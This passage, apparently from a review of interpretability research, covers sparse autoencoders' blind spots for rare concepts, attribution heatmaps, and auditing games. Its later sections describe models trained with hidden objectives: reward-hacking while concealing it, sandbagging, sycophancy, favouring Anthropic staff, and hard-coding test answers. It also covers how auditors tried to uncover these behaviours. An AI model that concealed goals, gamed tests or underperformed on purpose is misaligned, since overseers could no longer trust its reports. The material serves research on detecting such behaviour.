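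The researchers used single features to detect concepts in 113 classification tasks on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 features, BeFOND averaged 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best standard method they trained on the same 50 million tokens. BeFOND's accuracy also rose more as the dictionary grew. These tasks measure concept detection in general, so the direct evidence about rare features comes from the synthetic data. In that test, the dictionary had one entry for every feature, so it didn't have to omit any.

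The correction speeds up learning but doesn't change how much an entry lowers the loss. In the proof, plain gradient descent and the corrected version both approach the same lowest-loss dictionary. Rescaling also can't supply missing examples. A concept that occurs at 1 token in 10 million will appear about five times in 50 million tokens, and the method has to learn its direction from those five. BeFOND also needs more computation per activation because it computes feature activities in repeated steps instead of one.

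### How rare a concept can be and still get a feature

Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model. After training, they counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and as live otherwise.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live |
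|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Some of the dead features may just have been rare. A feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has a 99% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens. But Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features, which suggests they considered most of them wasted.

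Researchers tested whether a dictionary had a feature for a given concept by giving the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five most active features at the last token. Claude wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. If a feature represented the concept but its description left that concept out, the feature would have been counted as missing for that concept.

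When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model evidently represented much more than the dictionary captured.

The researchers then examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each occurred in text similar to the dictionary's training data. Elements that occurred often in the text almost always had a feature, while those that occurred rarely or not at all had none. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts in all four categories.

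For each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a feature at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than 1 in 12 million. When the researchers adjusted for the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

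Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rule is related to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item occurs about 1/*n* as often as the most common one. If training adds concepts roughly in order of frequency, the last to fit in a dictionary of *N* features will have a frequency proportional to 1/*N*. The worth calculation also implies that more frequent concepts are added first when concepts have similar strengths.

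The computation needed to train a dictionary rises faster than the dictionary's size. If each concept must appear a fixed number of times during training, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Templeton and colleagues state that computation is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Going from 12 million live features to a billion, about 83 times as many, would then require about 83 times the data and roughly 7,000 times the computation.

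Under this rule, how many live features a dictionary needs to capture the helpline's regional phrase depends on the training text. The phrase occurs in 1 message in 10,000, or once in 400,000 tokens if messages average 40 tokens, so a dictionary trained on helpline messages might need only about 400,000 live features. A dictionary trained on general web text would need 2,500 times as many if the phrase occurs there once in a billion tokens. These are rough guesses, since the rule comes from one model and from concepts with a single name, while the phrase has four words.

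Features for rare elements may be missing because the autoencoder had too few examples of them, or because Claude represented those elements less distinctly. The study also can't separate these explanations, because the dictionaries' training texts closely resembled Claude's, so the same concepts were rare in both. If the second explanation is right, training the dictionaries on more examples of those elements would help less.

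A dictionary can also preserve information about a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which can be identified by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with another for places in New York state. If the model represents the regional phrase by combining common features, the rebuilt activation could contain everything the model needs to misjudge the message, but an investigator who checked the features one at a time would find nothing unusual.

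### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Astronomers use the term "dark matter" for something they can't observe directly but whose effects they can see. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the term for two different things.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah discussed features too rare for any practical dictionary to include. A dictionary with 13 million features had some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must contain at least a hundred such places, so there could be at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found, all correspondingly rare. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves. Much of the model might never be observed unless someone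 invents a method orders of magnitude more efficient.

Anthropic asked readers to treat the post like preliminary thoughts shared at a lab meeting, and Olah presented this idea as a possibility. His estimate depends on each coffee shop having its own feature. If Claude identifies a shop by combining features for its street, its type of business and its name, we can't infer how many features it has from the number of places it knows. Olah also thought that these features would be "less important, since they're uncommon". That is reasonable for coffee shops, but it would not be for a rarely active feature that changed a medical or safety decision.

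In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) gave "dark matter" its other meaning, the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. This error, *x* − *x̂*, occurs on ordinary text as well as on rare concepts. They measured it on about 247,000 tokens for hundreds of dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

A linear formula applied to the original activation predicted roughly half of the reconstruction error, although the share varied between 15% and 72%. Larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the unpredicted part of the error stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active features per token was held constant.

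Some of the predictable part of the dictionary's error probably comes from features the dictionary has not yet learned, since this part shrinks in larger dictionaries. Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features. When they trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part, 59% of the variance in the unpredictable part remained unexplained, compared with 54% in the predictable part, and the features from the unpredictable part were somewhat harder for language models to describe. If they are right, a bigger dictionary may never remove the unpredictable part.

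The rare features Olah describes would barely affect these measurements. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of appearing anywhere in a sample of 247,000 tokens. A dictionary could reconstruct every activation in the sample perfectly and still lack features for millions of such concepts.

Very strong activations make the usual score, the share of variance that a dictionary explains, even less informative. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a few extreme values can dominate this score. Many language models produce huge activations at certain tokens, often regardless of the content, and use them to direct attention. As a result, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied lay along a single direction.

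Dictionaries rebuild this direction almost perfectly, and that hides their errors elsewhere. If the direction accounts for a share *w* of the variance, then

unexplained share outside it ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − *w*)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. To address this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. This reduced the unexplained variance outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, to about 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. Even the corrected score is an average over tokens, so a dictionary could still score well without including rare concepts.

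### When a general feature skips a particular case

A dictionary's feature for a general concept can fail to activate on some examples of that concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. It occurs when one concept always accompanies another, as starting with S always accompanies the word "short".

If the token "short" activates both a feature for "short" and a feature for "starts with S", each with strength 1 and in directions at right angles, the penalty is *k* times the total activity, or 2*k*. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41*k*. The penalty therefore favors a dictionary in which the "short" feature also carries the first-letter information and the "starts with S" feature stays inactive for that token.

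Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small simulation with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the autoencoder's unit for the general feature stopped activating wherever the specific feature was present. Both features still occurred often, the general one in 25% of cases and the specific one in 5%.

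The researchers found the same behaviour in Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to represent "starts with S", since it was active on most tokens that begin with the letter, but it was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Disabling this second feature made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction, which confirmed that the feature had absorbed that information.

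Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the dictionary's size or the number of active features didn't eliminate it. More training data may not help either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) later found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

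Suppose the helpline's staff use a distress feature to check whether the model has overlooked anyone. The dictionary also has a feature for "I can't cope", which occurs in 1 message in 500, and that feature has absorbed the distress direction. The distress feature will then be inactive on about 100 messages a day from people who say they can't cope. Staff won't find these messages by reading the texts that activate the distress feature.

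Absorption may not affect the regional phrase. A concept too rare to have its own feature can't absorb another feature, so the distress feature might still respond to a message that contains the phrase. Absorption mainly affects cases that are uncommon within a category but common enough to have their own feature.

An investigator who already has a category in mind can avoid absorption by training a simple classifier on labelled activations. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, such classifiers identified first letters better than any single feature from the dictionaries. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude more generally that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent from the model.

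### Different training runs find different features

Some concepts are missing from a dictionary by chance. Training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data can end with different features. Delisle and Tan cite an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which two runs on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

In five models where very strong activations dominated the variance, Delisle and Tan found that the features that mattered most to the model were less likely to recur between runs than features picked at random. They disabled features one at a time and ranked them by how much the model's predictions worsened. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features, depending on the model, had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. The cause was again the dominant direction, which each run rebuilt from a different set of features.

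After Delisle and Tan removed that direction from training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models, but across whole dictionaries the proportion remained between 44% and 68%. The correction therefore makes the top of the ranking reliable, while many of the other features still depend on the run. The ranking also averages the damage over ordinary text, so a feature that is active on one message in 10,000 would seldom rank near the top.

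The amount of training data affects which features a dictionary learns more than how accurately it reconstructs activations. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with dictionaries trained on 500 million. Those trained on only 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as those trained on the full amount. But for one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature in the full-data version, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million.

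Rare concepts may account for some of that difference. A concept that occurs at 1 token in 10 million has a 61% chance of not appearing in 5 million tokens, but appears about 50 times in 500 million. Such a concept contributes so little to the average error that a developer who stops training when the error levels off would see no sign that it was missing. But random differences between runs also reduce matches for common features, so the low match rate doesn't measure how many rare concepts are missing.

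Combining several dictionaries can recover some of what each one lacks. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested two ways to combine them. In naive bagging, they trained several autoencoders from different starting weights, averaged their outputs and pooled their features. In boosting, they trained each new autoencoder on the errors left by the previous ones. On three language models, these combinations reconstructed activations better than a single dictionary with the same total number of features, and their features were more consistent between runs.

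Boosting looks more promising for rare concepts. In the worth calculation, an entry for the common concept leaves an error of *k*/2, or 0.25, which is the strength at which a new entry stops being worthwhile. A rare concept with no entry leaves its full strength of 3. The second autoencoder therefore gains nothing by representing the common concept again, and the rare one faces less competition. In a real model, the leftover errors also include fine variations of common concepts, which still occur far more often than rare concepts. Gadgil and colleagues evaluated concept detection and the removal of misleading correlations, so their results don't establish how much boosting helps with rare concepts.

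### Training on specialised data

A more direct solution is to train the dictionary on texts where the concept is less rare. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed a way to do this when few suitable texts are available. They start with an existing general dictionary and a small set of texts on the subject of interest, search a large corpus for similar texts, and continue training the dictionary on those.

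For physics, the researchers began with 9,200 tokens from scientific papers, retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related web text, and continued training a Gemma-2b dictionary of 16,384 features on that text. This specialised dictionary reconstructed activations on physics papers better than one that had continued training on the whole web corpus. Retrieving text by meaning worked better than retrieving it by keywords, especially when the researchers tested the dictionary on physics questions in a different format. Training repeatedly on only the original 9,200 tokens made the results on those questions worse, probably because the dictionary had adapted to the format of the papers.

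Muhamed and colleagues also checked whether the gain extended to rare concepts. For each feature, they found the ten next tokens it made most likely. They grouped the tokens in the physics papers by frequency and counted how many in each group appeared on at least one feature's list. The specialised dictionary covered a significantly higher proportion of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a token can appear on a feature's list without the feature representing the concept the token names, and a concept that takes several words may not correspond to any single token.

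A second experiment tested whether specialised dictionaries were more useful for repairing a model. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by relying on gender. They then disabled gender-related features and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Specialised dictionaries, trained on 8 million tokens retrieved using five biographies, raised accuracy by 12.5% for the group the classifier identified least accurately.

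The result shows that specialised features allow finer control. It is weaker evidence that they help find unknown faults, because gender is a common concept and the researchers used labelled examples from all four groups to choose which features to disable.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss itself. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over a batch of *n* examples. Their alternative, tilted empirical risk minimization, minimizes

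(1/*t*) log[ (1/*n*) Σ exp(*t* × *L*ᵢ) ]

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on example *i*. When *t* is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and when *t* is very large, it approaches the loss on the worst example. Suppose a batch has 10,000 helpline messages and one contains a rare concept of strength 3 that the dictionary lacks. The other messages each have a loss of 1, and this one has a loss of 1 + 3² = 10. In an ordinary average, it has 0.01% of the weight. With *t* = 1, it has about 45%.

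Unlike the frequency correction in BeFOND, tilting changes which dictionary is best, so it can give an entry to a concept that the ordinary loss would leave out. But it gives more weight to every example the dictionary rebuilds badly, so a message full of corrupted characters would get the same boost as one with the regional phrase. Muhamed and colleagues say that tilted training covers more concepts but gives less precise control over each one.

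Another method changes the balance between common and rare examples by selecting training activations that are as far apart as possible, rather than at random. When Ghosh and colleagues tried this, language models could describe the resulting features more accurately in 79% of comparisons, but the dictionaries were worse at rebuilding activations. The selection also favoured unusually strong activations, which needn't come from rare concepts.

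Lamsiyah and colleagues report on Group Bias Adaptation, a training method designed to cover a chosen range of feature frequencies. In a synthetic test with 128 known features, the method recovered all of them when the range was right but only 3.9% when the range was wrong. The right range is hard to choose for a real model because nobody knows in advance how rare the undiscovered features are.

With specialised data, the investigator must instead know in advance which texts to start from. If the helpline's investigator starts from urgent messages that went unanswered, and 1 in 20 of them contains the regional phrase, the phrase will be 500 times as common as in ordinary traffic. Starting from typical distress messages would retrieve more like them, and the phrase might become even rarer than in ordinary traffic.

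## Confirming a suspected pattern and discovering an unknown one

An investigator who already has misrouted messages can use them to choose training texts for a dictionary, and one who suspects the regional phrase can test it in minutes. Someone who has just received the model and has no complaints to examine has neither advantage. To confirm a suspected pattern, an investigator picks inputs that contain its trigger and checks whether the model responds as expected. Discovering an unknown pattern requires the investigator to work out what to test, starting with only the model and some texts.

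A method can be excellent for confirmation and nearly useless for discovery. Suppose a heatmap puts the regional phrase at the top in 95% of the messages that contain it. An investigator who suspects the phrase and explains one such message has a 95% chance of confirming the fault. An investigator with no suspicion who reads 1,000 random heatmaps has only a 9.5% chance of having the phrase in the sample. If it is there and the heatmap highlights it, the investigator still has to realize that this highlight matters more than the others. If one investigator in four would, the chance of discovery is

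0.095 × 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.023

or about 2%. Testing the heatmap on messages that contain the phrase measures only the 0.95. A perfect heatmap would raise the chance of discovery from 2.3% to 2.4%.

### Planted words in text classifiers

Nobody has a full list of the patterns in a real model, so researchers test explanation methods by planting a pattern and checking whether the explanation shows it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues did this with three kinds of word pattern in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). In the first, a single special word determined the label. In the second, the word determined the label only if another special word was also present. In the third, the order of two special words determined the label.

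The researchers copied random training texts, inserted the special words into the copies and set the labels to match, which made the training set 20% larger. They did this with short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments rated for toxicity, and trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word. Planting the patterns lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at test scores would have had little reason to worry.

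The researchers verified that the models had learned the patterns by testing them on texts where only the special words predicted the label. Models trained with the planted examples classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, compared with 50% for models trained without them. A faithful heatmap therefore had to rank the special words highest. The table shows the average share of the top places that these words occupied on the short film reviews (first place for a single word, the first two for a pair).

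| Attribution method | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Small technical choices also mattered. When the researchers reduced BERT's gradients to one number per word by averaging them instead of measuring their size, the score for a single word fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had also averaged gradients when they tried to discover single planted words in film reviews, and they succeeded only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this to the averaging.

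The methods also disagreed on ordinary text. In one review, the size of BERT's gradient ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, LIME ranked it as the least important, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names couldn't tell whether this review supported the suspicion. With planted words, the researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell which method was correct.

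All of these scores measure how well a method confirms a pattern that the developer already suspects. Every test text contained the special words, and the planted examples made up a sixth of the training data. Bastings and colleagues recommend that developers first decide what type of pattern they suspect, then use planted examples to find the method that best reveals that type. Developers don't have to name the exact words, so this goes some way towards discovery. But they still have to apply the method to a text that contains the real pattern, and the pattern has to be a type that highlighted words can show. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen heatmaps.

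### Testing people who did not know the fault

The clearest comparison of the two tasks comes from image models. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task.

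The researchers trained such models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the signal. They called a model spurious if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for each signal.

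They then compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Better if | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | spurious model on an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | high | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
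| Unknown signal | spurious model and normal model, both on images without the signal | low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | spurious model and normal model, both on images with the signal | low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

When an image contained the tag, the spurious model's heatmaps marked it fairly well. They didn't mark the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there. The normal model's heatmaps often marked the tag too, although that model didn't use it, so an investigator who saw a highlighted tag could easily conclude that the normal model relied on it. Guided backpropagation, the method that marked the tag best, was also the most prone to this error.

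Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps don't reveal an unknown signal when none of the images contains it. Their figures leave some room for doubt. Guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both models (a similarity score of 0.75), but the other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. However, two normal models trained separately would also produce somewhat different maps, and an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare it with.

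The researchers tested two other types of explanation. The first, concept activation, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the investigator defines with example images. It revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as regions of the hand and wrist, the scores didn't distinguish spurious models from normal ones. The second, software that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

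The remaining type ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When a test image contained the signal, the training images that most influenced the spurious model's prediction tended to contain it too, which is a useful clue. But the investigator has to choose a test image with the signal and then notice what the training images have in common. A standard quality check for these rankings measures the share of influential images that belong to the correct class. This share was higher when the model was spurious, so the check could give an investigator false confidence.

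Finally, the researchers asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

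| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious model. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the midpoint of the scale, so they may have made people more cautious. But people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. With a warning, only the people who saw concept activation explanations rejected the spurious model. Concept activation can score only concepts that someone has supplied, so of the three methods it depends most on already suspecting a pattern.

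These results come from images, and a highlighted word may be easier to interpret than a highlighted patch of an X-ray. The signals also marked a whole class, so they were not rare in training. The participants, who didn't know about the signals, missed them even though they were far more common than the helpline's regional phrase.

The measure for unknown signals does resemble the helpline case, because the investigator sees only inputs without the trigger. The effects of words add up in that example, so a second model that ignored the regional phrase but was otherwise identical would produce the same heatmap for every message without the phrase, and the similarity would be 1.

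### Whether a program can detect what people miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded directly to the doubt about those weak similarities in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, where they argue that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. On a simple dataset of shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.0 that ideal heatmaps scored. The researchers replaced the human judge with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious model.

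In theory, this approach measures how much information the explanations contain. If a classifier sees equal numbers of explanations from spurious and normal models, its lowest possible average loss, in bits, is

1 − *D*

where *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. *D* is 0 if the sets have the same distribution, which leaves the classifier guessing, and 1 if they never overlap. In practice, the classifiers weren't good enough for their loss to give a reliable estimate of *D*, so the researchers reported accuracy instead, where guessing scores 50%.

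For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones to recognize shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The hardest test used images without the signal, from classes never associated with it. With heatmaps, the classifier's accuracy on these images was 59% to 69% for flat shapes and 98% to 100% for rendered three-dimensional ones. With influential training examples it was 62% to 86%, and with extracted concepts 56% to 65%.

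Cardozo and colleagues point out that the heatmaps for the three-dimensional shapes show nothing a person would recognize as a sign of the fault. They conclude that explanations often contain information about unknown signals that people can't perceive. This conclusion corrects the pessimistic reading of Adebayo and colleagues' results.

It answers the objection only in part, because the classifier was trained on 70 models that relied on the same signal, so the fault it detected was already known. The helpline's investigator would have to train dozens of models with the regional-phrase fault and dozens without it, which would require already knowing about the phrase. It would be much better evidence of discovery if a classifier trained on squares and stripes then recognized models relying on noise.

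The result may also depend on how common the signal was in training. If a model can recognize a class by its stripe, training puts less pressure on it to learn the shape, which could change how it processes images without the stripe. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that a spurious signal can affect what a model extracts even from unrelated classes. A phrase that occurs in a tiny share of training messages probably has little effect on how a model processes other messages, so explanations of those messages would probably show much weaker signs of it.

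### Audits of language models

Researchers now run similar tests on large language models, with behaviours instead of visual signals. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to identify it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two games from 2025. In Anthropic's game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring used to train it and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams identified the objective. In the other game, by Taylor and colleagues, questioning the models without looking inside them wasn't enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

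The successful teams did more than confirm a suspected pattern, since nobody had told them the objective. But people playing such a game know that there may be something to find, so they can treat every oddity as a clue. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study did worse without that knowledge. Auditors also get more chances to notice an objective that influences many answers than a fault that only five messages a day trigger.

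A single game tests one model, and the same people can't play it again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate them. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model received stronger training against confessing.

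The investigating agent had to identify the planted behaviour. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and most sets added one tool:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated openings of documents, which the model continues | 58.0% |
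| Many generated contexts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated prompts with the first words of the model's answer supplied | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. Their advantage came from a second language model that wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time; the same techniques didn't help when the agent had to write the prompts itself. Five tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse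 autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model.

How often a behaviour appeared seems to have mattered a great deal. Flattery, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment show up in ordinary conversation, and the agent reliably found them just by chatting. It rarely identified the behaviour of a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. Sheshadri and colleagues established that each behaviour exists by testing the model on 50 scenarios written to bring it out, but they didn't measure how often ordinary users would encounter it.

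The model that favoured Anthropic researchers is the closest of these cases to the helpline's fault, because its behaviour depended on a specific detail in the user's message. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried different affiliations and noticed the favouritism. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 of the version trained on conversations. Both versions had the milder training against confession.

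This counts as discovery because the tool supplied a trigger that the agent hadn't thought of. However, the trigger was common in the training data. Half of the 6,000 training conversations demonstrated the behaviour, and the document version learned from 40,000 texts about it. Suppose instead that a chatbot had learned a trigger from 1 in 10,000 of its training conversations, and that it wrote users' messages containing the trigger at the same rate. A batch of 100 messages would have only about a 1% chance of including it.

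Sparse autoencoders had their clearest success with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits, but with features from a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8. The tool listed the features most active on 50 general questions about the model. Several of these features concerned AI governance and regulation, and the agent followed them to the bias. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 audits. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the gain may be smaller on a new model.

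The general questions worked because training had left traces outside the situations where the behaviour appears, much as the signals did in Cardozo and colleagues' image models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than a model whose faults emerged gradually, because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of a model. In 2025, Minder and colleagues used such traces directly. Their agent compared a model's activations before and after additional training and identified the subject of that training significantly better than agents that could only question the model.

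The agent often failed even when it had the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. When the agent had records of automated test conversations, it questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did without them, and in half of the audits that used the records, those questions were about ideas taken from the records. Pushing a model towards honesty made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

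Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools outside full audits in two ways, which correspond to confirmation and discovery. In the first, a language model knew the planted behaviour and judged whether a tool's output contained evidence of it. In the second, a language model saw only the output and had to guess the behaviour. They describe recognizing evidence for a known behaviour as easier than producing the right hypothesis, and they found that tools whose output contained relevant evidence didn't always improve the full audits. A tool that scores well when the judge knows the behaviour may therefore be of little use for discovering an unknown one.

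The researchers also had a language model search 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. It found that some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's next message. This occurred in 20.3% of the transcripts, almost all from models with the stronger training against confession. The cause was a mistake in the data for that training, where 11.2% of examples on average had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

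Nobody had suspected this fault, so the search made the kind of discovery that tests with planted behaviours only imitate, but the fault was very common. The search also flagged other unplanned behaviours. When the researchers repeated several of the prompts, about 17,000 times in total, these behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of answers. The researchers suggested that they might be due to random sampling rather than real side effects of training. This is a sensible way to check whether training went wrong, but the same check would also discount a dangerous answer that a chatbot gives once in 1,000 attempts.

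### Using sparse autoencoders to find unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders did poorly in these audits, yet some researchers think their main strength is discovering unknown patterns. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that opinions of the method conflict because they rest on two kinds of experiment. The method tends to do worse than alternatives when researchers specify a concept in advance. In 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used sparse autoencoder features didn't outperform those that used the model's activations directly, even when one class was much smaller than the other. In another study, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the feature for it. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

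Peng and colleagues think these failures are unsurprising, because a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly and so can't contain more information about a known concept than the activations do. When nobody can name the concept in advance, direct classifiers and prompts are weaker, because a classifier needs labelled examples and a prompt needs a description of the concept. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary instead offers a long list of candidate concepts to check.

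The main example is a method that Movva and colleagues developed for finding which features of text predict an outcome, such as why some news headlines attract more readers. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the features that best predict readership, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Researchers who applied a similar procedure to people's ratings of chatbot answers found that raters often preferred toxic answers.

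Researchers can use an autoencoder feature to discover a hypothesis, then test it without the autoencoder by labeling the texts directly for that concept. A feature that misses some examples can still suggest the right hypothesis, even though it would make a poor detector.

Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Such a concept may be common, and selecting features by how well they predict an outcome favours common ones. If a feature is present in a share *p* of texts and shifts the outcome by *b*, independently of other features, it accounts for

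*p*(1 − *p*)*b*²

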